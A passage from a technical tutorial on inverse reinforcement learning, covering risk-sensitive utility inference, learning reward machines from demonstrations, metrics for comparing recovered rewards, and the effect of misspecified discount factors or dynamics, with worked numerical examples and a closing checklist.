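If the demonstrator takes the sure 50 but the current utility favours the gamble, step 3 raises the utility of 50 and lowers the utilities of 0 and 150. Kitaoka and Eto's algorithm makes the same kind of correction to the weights on several objectives, whereas step 3 adjusts a separate utility for each possible return.

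Lazzati and Metelli prove that TRACTOR-UL gets within any chosen shortfall ε with high probability, given enough data and an exact version of step 4. Halving ε under this guarantee requires about 16 times as many demonstrations, compared with about four times as many when checking a single utility with CATY-UL.

### People who took their winnings into account

They also asked 15 lab members what they would do in a five-step game with four levels. At each step, a player can stay on the same level for a fixed payment, take double the payment with a one-in-five chance of falling a level, or take nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up. The fixed payment is 30 euros on the second level, where the game starts, and 500 euros on the top one. The participants chose an action for 33 combinations of level, step and winnings so far.

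Ten of the 15 participants chose different actions at the same level and step depending on their winnings. A model of behaviour that ignores winnings can represent these answers only as ties or noise. However, every question stated the winnings, which may have suggested to participants that they should consider them. A change of action also does not show that a participant was maximising an expected utility.

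Lazzati and Metelli then compared several utilities by measuring how far, in percentage terms, each participant's plan fell short of the best plan under that utility. The average shortfall was 28 percent for a linear utility, 13 percent for a square root and 45 percent for a square. This is weaker evidence of risk aversion than it appears, because taking a square root shrinks any proportional shortfall. Someone certain to earn 72 percent of the best possible return would have shortfalls of 28, 15 and 48 percent, whatever their attitude to risk.

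A fourth utility came from separate questions in which each participant named the chance of winning 5,000 euros that they considered as good as a given sure amount. Its average shortfall was 22 percent. For one participant its shortfall was 2 percent, compared with 25 percent for the square root. For two others, every utility gave a shortfall of about 1 percent or less, so their behaviour in this game is almost no evidence of their attitude to risk.

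### When the reward is unknown too

Learning the reward and the utility together is harder because a change in one can offset a change in the other. If each episode ends with a single payment, the two are impossible to separate. With no earlier winnings, a gambler with a square-root utility and rewards of 50 and 150 behaves exactly like one with a linear utility and rewards of 7.07 and 12.25. After winning 1,000, the two gamblers choose differently, because only the linear gambler would still take the sure option.

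The analyst can use such evidence only if they know how much reward the demonstrator has accumulated, which depends on the unknown reward. The enlarged state must therefore contain the whole history instead of a single total. With five possible actions, there are almost ten million action sequences after ten steps. Lazzati and Metelli leave the joint problem to future work. Their method suits games for money better than driving, where nobody knows the driver's reward in advance.

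Some earlier methods infer both a reward and an attitude to risk, but they do not let the choice depend on earlier winnings. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) uses coherent risk measures, which model a cautious person as someone who considers a range of probabilities and prepares for the worst of them. If the gambler treats the chance of winning as anything from 0.3 to 0.5, the gamble is worth 0.3 × 150 = 45 in the worst case, so the gambler takes the sure 50. Earlier winnings of 1,000 add 1,000 to the value of both options, so the choice stays the same. The method described people's driving better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) reduce the number of demonstrations needed by choosing situations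 likely to reveal the limits of this range.

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead fits value functions based on psychological models of choice, and tests them on a gridworld and a model of ride-sharing passengers. According to Lazzati and Metelli, its demonstrator also bases its actions only on the current state.

### Reward machines

Sometimes the relevant part of the history is an event. For example, a walker in a corridor has to collect a key at the left end and then open a door at the right end. In the middle square, it goes left before it has the key and right afterwards. The total reward so far is zero both times, so no utility function of the return can explain the difference.

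A reward machine supplies the missing memory. It is a small automaton with a set of nodes, one of which is the starting node, and a list of events. For each node and event, it specifies the next node and a reward. A labelling function specifies which event each state of the environment triggers. For the corridor, these rules are enough:

| Current node | Event | Next node | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
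| No key | reaches the key | Has key | 0 |
| Has key | reaches the door | Done | 1 |

In all other cases the node stays the same and the reward is zero. If the state includes both the square and the node, the reward no longer depends on the earlier history of the episode.

This resembles the mouse that switches from "thirsty" to "tired", but in a reward machine a particular event always triggers the switch, and the demonstrator plans for it. The walker fetches the key only because it will later be rewarded at the door. The switching methods don't model this planning, so they would need a separate reward for fetching the key.

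### Inferring the machine from behaviour

*Learning Reward Machines* (2021) shows how a program can learn a machine from its own experience, during which it receives the rewards. Someone who watches a demonstrator sees neither the rewards nor the nodes. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, solve this problem for a soft-optimal demonstrator when the observer knows the transition probabilities and which states trigger which events:

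1. Record the demonstrator's action probabilities in each state after each sequence of events, up to a certain length.
2. List all pairs of event sequences after which the demonstrator acts differently in the same state. The two sequences in a pair must lead to different nodes.
3. Look for a machine with one node that satisfies all these conditions. If there is none, try two nodes, then three, and so on.
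4. Treat each combination of state and node as a state, and fit a reward that depends only on the node and the event.

Step 3 uses a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. Each value records whether a given event leads from one node to another. In the corridor, the walker heads for the key, then for the door, and then moves at random because its moves no longer affect its reward. These three patterns of behaviour require three nodes.

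If the environment has n states and the machine has at most u nodes, sequences of length nu² are always long enough to reveal every difference between the true machine and a candidate. When the two machines run side by side, there are at most nu² combinations of an environment state and a node from each machine, so any longer sequence visits some combination twice. Cutting out the loop between the two visits doesn't change where the sequence ends, so any disagreement between the machines also shows up in a shorter sequence.

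This bound can be much larger than necessary. In one test, a robot patrolled four rooms in a fixed order on a 16-square grid. The machine has four nodes, so the bound is 256, but sequences of length 6 were enough. The method found six machines, which were identical except for the names of the nodes. When Shehab and colleagues put a hallway between the rooms, they used sequences of length 9, because the robot triggers extra hallway events as it moves between rooms.

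The patrol test produced 168,341 pairs of sequences that had to lead to different nodes. The number fell to 7,264 under the assumption that immediately repeating an event never changes the node. This assumption is reasonable for a patrol, where it doesn't matter how long the robot stays in a room, but would be wrong for a task such as pressing a button twice.

All of this requires exact action probabilities. With a limited number of demonstrations, the observed action frequencies will usually differ slightly between two histories that lead to the same node. If the method treated every such difference as real, it would add nodes that do not exist. The 2025 paper leaves this problem to future work.

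### Machines that behaviour cannot tell apart

Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent in an environment if they lead to the same soft-optimal behaviour after every possible history. Renaming a machine's nodes never changes behaviour, and neither does changing its rules for sequences of events that cannot occur in the environment. For example, if the walker has to pass the key to get to the door, no demonstration can show what the machine does when the walker reaches the door first.

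A more serious case is a robot that has to stack blocks in configuration a and then b without passing through a forbidden configuration d. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. If it goes through d, it receives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. Its actions no longer matter after either outcome, so it moves at random. With four nodes allowed, the method found more than 1,000 machines that fit. With three, it found only one, not counting renamed copies. This machine predicts the robot's behaviour correctly, but it uses the same final node for success and failure, so that node does not show whether the robot completed the task.

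Potential shaping also applies to machines, with the node as part of the state. Suppose the original machine gives a reward of 1 at the door, and the discount factor is 0.9. A second machine gives 0.45 for collecting the key, −0.05 for each step with the key before the door, and 0.5 at the door. Every path has the same return under both machines, so we cannot tell from the walker's behaviour whether it values the key for its own sake. This ambiguity is harmless on a new map with the same machine and discount factor. It matters if the episode ends as soon as the walker has the key, because only the second machine then rewards fetching it.

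### Finding the events as well

Often nobody knows which states matter. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers the labelling function along with the machine. The method compares sequences of states instead of sequences of events, and the solver assigns an event to each state. The sufficient length is still nu², but the search is larger. For the patrol task, 64 true-or-false values describe the machine if the four room labels are known, compared with 512 if each of the 16 squares could trigger its own event. The method can also reduce the data needed by querying for extensions of particular trajectories.

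When demonstrations are recorded as camera images, the learner doesn't even have a list of states. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, assume that demonstrators spend more time at subgoals than elsewhere. A pretrained network turns each video frame into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar frames. Each group becomes a node in the reward machine, with an arrow between two nodes wherever a demonstration went from one group to the other. The method needed one demonstration for stacking three blocks in a fixed order and six for placing three blocks in any order, one for each possible order.

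This method recovers the steps of a task but not the demonstrator's reward. Baert and colleagues assign a reward of 1 to the final node themselves and add shaping to speed up training. A pause that does not mark a subgoal could also look like one. The current image shows which blocks are in place, so an ordinary reward on images could also represent these tasks. The tests therefore do not show that the method can recover a dependence on the past.

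Other methods infer a rule for which sequences complete the task, without assigning rewards to individual steps. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) searches a given set of rules for the one that best explains the demonstrations, and *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) extends the search to automata. *LATMOS* (2025) infers every part of the automaton, including its inputs. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (2024) also estimates how often demonstrators take each transition. For example, if nine in ten demonstrators place the red block first, the automaton can allow either order and still record the preference.

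### Telling a utility from a machine

A small machine can also reproduce the choices that a utility would produce. If the gambler has only ever had winnings of nothing or 1,000, a machine with two nodes, one before the big win and one after it, fits every choice. An experimenter can tell the two explanations apart by changing the earlier prize. The square-root utility predicts that the gambler takes the sure 50 after winning 5 and the gamble after winning 10, while the machine makes no prediction for either amount. The experimenter can also let the gambler reach the same total in different ways, such as one win of 1,000 or ten wins of 100. A utility on the return predicts the same choice in both cases, so if the choices differ consistently, the gambler is responding to something other than the total.

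## Testing the recovered rewards and acting on them

The easiest test is to predict demonstrations that the fitting method never used. This does not require labels or the true reward, so it is often the only test available for real data, as it was for the Porto taxi trips. The analyst should hold out whole demonstrations, and the model must predict each action before receiving it.

Held-out likelihood cannot distinguish between rewards that produce the same behaviour, such as the plain and shaped rewards in the two-state environment. It can also miss important differences. In the gridworlds of Snoswell and colleagues, solutions with nearly equal likelihoods differed clearly in their groups and rewards.

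When the true groups are known, the analyst can compare the recovered groups with them. Snoswell and colleagues measured the grouping error as

1 − (I − I₀) / (H − I₀),

where I is the mutual information between the recovered and true groups, I₀ is its average for random groups, and H is the larger of the two groupings' entropies. The formula accepts responsibilities as well as definite labels, and subtracting I₀ removes the agreement that would arise by chance.

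Such scores penalise extra groups even if no group mixes two goals. If a method splits each of six equal groups cleanly in half, the normalised mutual information is 2 log 6 / (log 6 + log 12) = 0.84. Mone, Oliehoek and Siebert got this score on Reacher, where their method split each target by elbow position, so the split alone can explain why the score was below 1. Good groups are also weak evidence of good rewards, since on Hopper their groups were perfect but the learned rewards were still 0.56 away from the true ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

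### Matching two sets of rewards

The expected value difference compares one recovered reward with one true reward. When there are several of each, the analyst has to decide which to compare, and the two sets may differ in the number of rewards or in their shares. Earlier studies averaged the loss over a sample of demonstrations, so the result depended on the sample. Snoswell and colleagues compare the two sets directly.

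Suppose 60 percent of drivers want speed and 40 percent want safety. A method recovers two rewards, X and Y, and gives each a share of 50 percent. The table shows the expected value difference for each pair.

| True reward | Loss from acting on X | Loss from acting on Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed, share 0.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Safety, share 0.4 | 8 | 1 |

X matches speed, but its share is too small to cover all the drivers who want speed. The best matching assigns all of X to speed and splits Y, with 0.1 going to the rest of speed and 0.4 to safety. The total loss is 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4. With the correct shares it would be 0.4, so most of the loss comes from the wrong shares rather than the error in Y.

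In general, let e_ij be the loss from acting on recovered reward j when the true reward is i. The metric chooses nonnegative amounts w_ij to minimise

Σ_ij w_ij e_ij,

where the amounts for each true reward add up to its share, and so do the amounts for each recovered reward. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, like shipping goods from warehouses to shops as cheaply as possible, and standard software solves it quickly. Snoswell and colleagues suggest looking at the pairs with the largest losses to find out which part of a model needs work.

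The metric is zero exactly when the rewards can be split and paired so that both rewards in each pair have the same best policies. It therefore does not penalize duplicates. A method that recovered the speed reward twice, with a share of 0.3 each time, and the safety reward once would get a perfect score. Missing a rare intention also has little effect. If the intention has a share of 1 percent and a loss of 10, missing it raises the total by only 0.1.

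The score also depends on the scale of the true rewards. If the researchers had multiplied the safety reward by ten, its row in the table would count ten times as much. Snoswell and colleagues can divide the total by the average gap between the best and worst policies, which puts the score between 0 and 1 but does not change the rows' relative weights. Like the ordinary expected value difference, the metric requires the true rewards.

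### New dynamics and reward distances

A reward that only encodes the demonstrated behaviour can score perfectly in the original environment. Researchers can detect this by changing the transitions, training a new policy on the recovered reward and measuring that policy's return under the true reward. A poor result may come from the reward or from the training, so they should also train a policy on the true reward for comparison, as Fu and colleagues did with the disabled ant.

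Many studies use weaker tests. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains policies on its recovered rewards in a maze and a simulated kitchen. For two tasks with more dimensions, it checks only whether the reward separates good trajectories from bad ones. A reward for staying close to the demonstrated path could pass this check and still fail if a wall moved.

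Success in one new environment does not guarantee success in another. Skalse and Abate prove that when rewards may depend on where an action leads, and the transitions change at all, then for any observed behaviour there are two rewards that fit it equally well but rank policies in opposite ways in the new environment. The paper on the *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* describes its recovered rewards as "transferable across dynamics", but demonstrations from a single environment cannot guarantee this without further assumptions. Demonstrations from different environments can help. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that linearly independent transition matrices across environments guarantee transfer even if the reward is not fully identified.

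**Distances that ignore harmless differences.** Researchers who know the true reward can also compare it with the recovered one directly, after removing differences that do not affect how policies compare. Skalse and Abate define a family of such distances, called STARC metrics. One version has three steps:

1. Choose any reference policy and compute its expected return V(s) from each state. Replace each reward r(s, a) with r(s, a) − V(s) + γE[V(s′)], which removes potential shaping.
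2. Divide the result by its length as a vector, which removes the scale.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The answer lies between 0, for rewards that rank all policies the same way, and 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite ways.

In the two-state environment, with "always stay" as the reference policy, both the plain and the shaped reward give 0 for staying and −1.39 for switching after the first step, so the distance is 0. With the funnel's transitions, the plain reward still gives −1.39 for switching in both states, but the shaped reward gives −0.89 in state 1 and −1.89 in state 2, so the distance is 0.17. The analyst therefore has to calculate the distance with the transitions of the environment where the reward will be used.

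Skalse and Abate prove that this distance limits the harm a recovered reward can do. If a program replaces one policy with another that scores at least as high under the recovered reward, the true return falls by at most a constant times the distance times the gap between the best and worst true returns. They also prove a matching lower bound, so when the distance is large, some such replacement substantially lowers the true return. The expected value difference depends only on the best policy for each reward, but a program that is still learning also has to choose between imperfect policies.

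The distance of 0.56 on Hopper comes from an older measure, EPIC, which does not use the environment's transitions and gives weaker guarantees.

Snoswell and colleagues object that such distances are symmetric, while the harm from an error depends on which reward is the true one. If the true reward is constant, acting on any other reward does no harm. If the true reward is at one particular place and the recovered reward is constant, nothing directs the program there. The distance is the same in both cases, so the expected value difference better measures the harm a particular mistake would do.

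### Wrong models of behaviour

A method can do well on all these tests in simulations where the demonstrator behaves exactly as the method assumes, but real people do not behave that way. Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the assumed model of behaviour are harmless, meaning that the recovered reward still ranks all policies correctly in the original environment.

For the soft-optimal model, the only harmless error is assuming the wrong amount of randomness. If demonstrators are twice as consistent as the analyst assumes, the recovered reward is twice as large as it should be, which does not affect the ranking. The error is harmless even if the amount of randomness depends on the reward. Any other error can change the ranking for some rewards. If the analyst instead models the demonstrator as perfect, any error in the model can change the ranking.

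Skalse and Abate also study Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, who choose actions with probabilities based on the ordinary long-run values instead of the soft ones. If the recovered reward only has to produce the correct optimal policies, inference with this model still works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. An analyst who only wants good behaviour in the original environment can therefore use a fairly crude model of the demonstrator.

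**A slightly wrong discount factor.** In the two-state environment, the demonstrator stays 80 percent of the time and has a discount factor of 0.5. An analyst who assumes 0.49 can fit this behaviour perfectly with any reward of the form log π(a | s) + v(s) − 0.49E[v(s′)]. Suppose the analyst's method returns v = 200 in state 1 and 0 in state 2.

For the true discount factor, the last term should have been −0.5E[v(s′)]. The recovered reward therefore contains an extra 0.01 × 200 = 2 for every step that ends in state 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, a soft-optimal agent with this reward stays in state 2 only 23 percent of the time. But if the analyst uses 0.49 for both fitting and prediction, the model's prediction is the correct 80 percent and doesn't reveal the error.

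The extra reward is the error in the discount factor multiplied by v, and the behaviour does not limit v. This is why Skalse and Abate find that, in the worst case, no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe if actions affect the future. With v = 0, the method would have returned the plain reward, which gives the right behaviour with either discount factor.

**Slightly wrong dynamics.** Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal chance, and the reward is 200 for A and −200 for B. The average is zero, so the demonstrator behaves as if both rewards were zero. If an analyst puts the chance of reaching A at 51 percent, the average becomes 4, which may be enough to change the best action. This example cannot arise if the reward depends only on the current state and action, because the reward is then the same whether the action leads to A or B. As Skalse and Abate point out, such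 restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them, and other errors remain possible.

People are unlikely to match the assumed discount factor exactly. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research finding that hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount per step shrinks as the delay grows, describes people better than a constant factor. An analyst can at least repeat the fit with slightly different discount factors and transition probabilities, then evaluate all the recovered rewards in the same environment. If the best policy changes, the data do not support a firm conclusion about which policy is best.

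**Nearly indifferent demonstrators.** Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the recovered reward. If a demonstrator chooses left 50.1 percent of the time, right will often outnumber left in a sample of 1,000 choices. The recovered reward then favours right, and its distance from the true reward is 1, the largest possible. This error matters less than the distance suggests, because the demonstrator barely prefers left and the distance ignores the strength of the preference. But the analyst cannot avoid the problem by excluding small rewards, because a large shaping term can make a nearly indifferent demonstrator's reward look large.

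### Averaging the recovered rewards

A program that has recovered several rewards may have to help a person whose intention it can only guess from a short demonstration. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues average the rewards, weighting each by its responsibility for the new demonstration, and find the best policy for the average. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward times how often the policy visits that pair. Averaging the returns is therefore the same as averaging the rewards, so the program needs to plan only once. If the rewards are all in the same units, the resulting policy has the highest expected return.

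Suppose the responsibilities are 0.6 for intention A and 0.4 for intention B, and the program can go left, go right or wait.

| Action | Payoff under A | Payoff under B | Average | Average with B's payoffs halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 10 | −20 | −2 | 2 |
| Right | −20 | 10 | −8 | −10 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Waiting has the highest average. If we halve all of B's payoffs, going left has the highest average, by 2 to 0.8. A demonstrator with intention B who always picks the best action would go right in both cases, so that demonstrator's behaviour can't show which payoffs are correct, however much of it we observe. If we multiply B's payoffs by c, the program goes left when c is below 0.64, waits when c is between 0.64 and 3.5, and goes right when c is above 3.5.

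Potential shaping does not cause this problem in the original environment, because it does not change the difference in expected return between any two policies under each intention, and therefore does not change the average difference across intentions.

**When behaviour fixes the scale.** A soft-optimal demonstrator's mistakes do reveal the scale. With the original payoffs, going right under B is worth 9 more than waiting, so the demonstrator goes right about 8,100 (e⁹) times as often as they wait. With the halved payoffs, the ratio is about 90 (e^4.5). A few hundred choices are usually enough to distinguish the two scales.

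This works only if the analyst knows how random the demonstrators' choices are under one intention compared with the other. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set the randomness parameter to 0.5 for every intention. If the correct value is different but still the same for all intentions, every reward is wrong by the same factor and the decision does not change. But if people with intention B are usually in a hurry and choose twice as randomly, the method recovers payoffs for B that are half their true size. That error would be harmless if the program used only B's reward, but because it combines two rewards, it goes left when it should wait.

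The analyst could rescale every reward so that the gap between its best and worst outcomes is 1. The program would then wait whether or not B's payoffs had been halved. This rescaling is a convention, like Kim and colleagues' rule that each reward must sum to 1. It assumes that the stakes are equal for every intention, so someone who mildly prefers one route would count as much as someone who needs to reach a hospital.

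### Deciding without a common scale

The program could ask the person whether they want to go left or right. If the answer is reliable, the program earns 10 under either intention with the original payoffs, compared with an average of 1 for waiting. With B's payoffs halved, it earns 8 on average, compared with 2 for going left. Asking therefore gains 9 in the first case and 6 in the second, so it is worthwhile under either scale if the question itself reduces the payoff by less than 6.

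If the program cannot make queries, it can observe more behaviour. Once the responsibility of A reaches 0.95, going left has the highest average payoff unless B's payoffs are more than eight times as large as in the table. More behaviour can also rule out some candidate rewards. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity as the largest shortfall of the true best policy under any reward that still fits the data. In practice nobody knows the true best policy, but an analyst can calculate the same worst case for a policy they are considering, given a convention for the scale of the rewards.

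The third option is to choose an action that is acceptable under every plausible reward. This requires a reference point, because adding a constant to a reward changes which payoffs are negative without changing behaviour. If waiting is the reference, going left is better than waiting under A and worse under B, and the reverse is true of going right. Neither is acceptable under both, so the program waits, regardless of how either reward is scaled. The drawback is that this rule makes the program cautious. If the person wants to go left, waiting yields 9 less than going left would, and as the list of plausible rewards grows, actions other than waiting will be acceptable less often.

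### Checklist

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reward for people with different goals | Each person's repeated choices in the same state are correlated | Fit several intentions, after checking for missing variables |
| Too many groups | One reward predicts two groups' held-out demonstrations as well as two rewards do | Merge the groups |
| Poor local optimum | Restarts give similar likelihoods but different groups | Start from clusters of demonstrations and compare the groups |
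| Overfitted nonlinear reward | Irrelevant features get weight, or predictions fail on a new map | Use a stronger penalty or more demonstrations |
| Reward that holds only in the original environment | A new policy trained on it fails after the transitions change | Add demonstrations from a different environment |
| Wrong discount factor or dynamics | Small changes to either alter the best policy | Measure them better, and rely only on conclusions that survive the changes |
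| Systematic mistakes recovered as preferences | People say they regret what the reward favours | Model the mistake, or ask about it |
| Unknown scale between intentions | Halving or doubling one reward changes the decision | Ask, gather more behaviour, or choose what is acceptable under every plausible reward |
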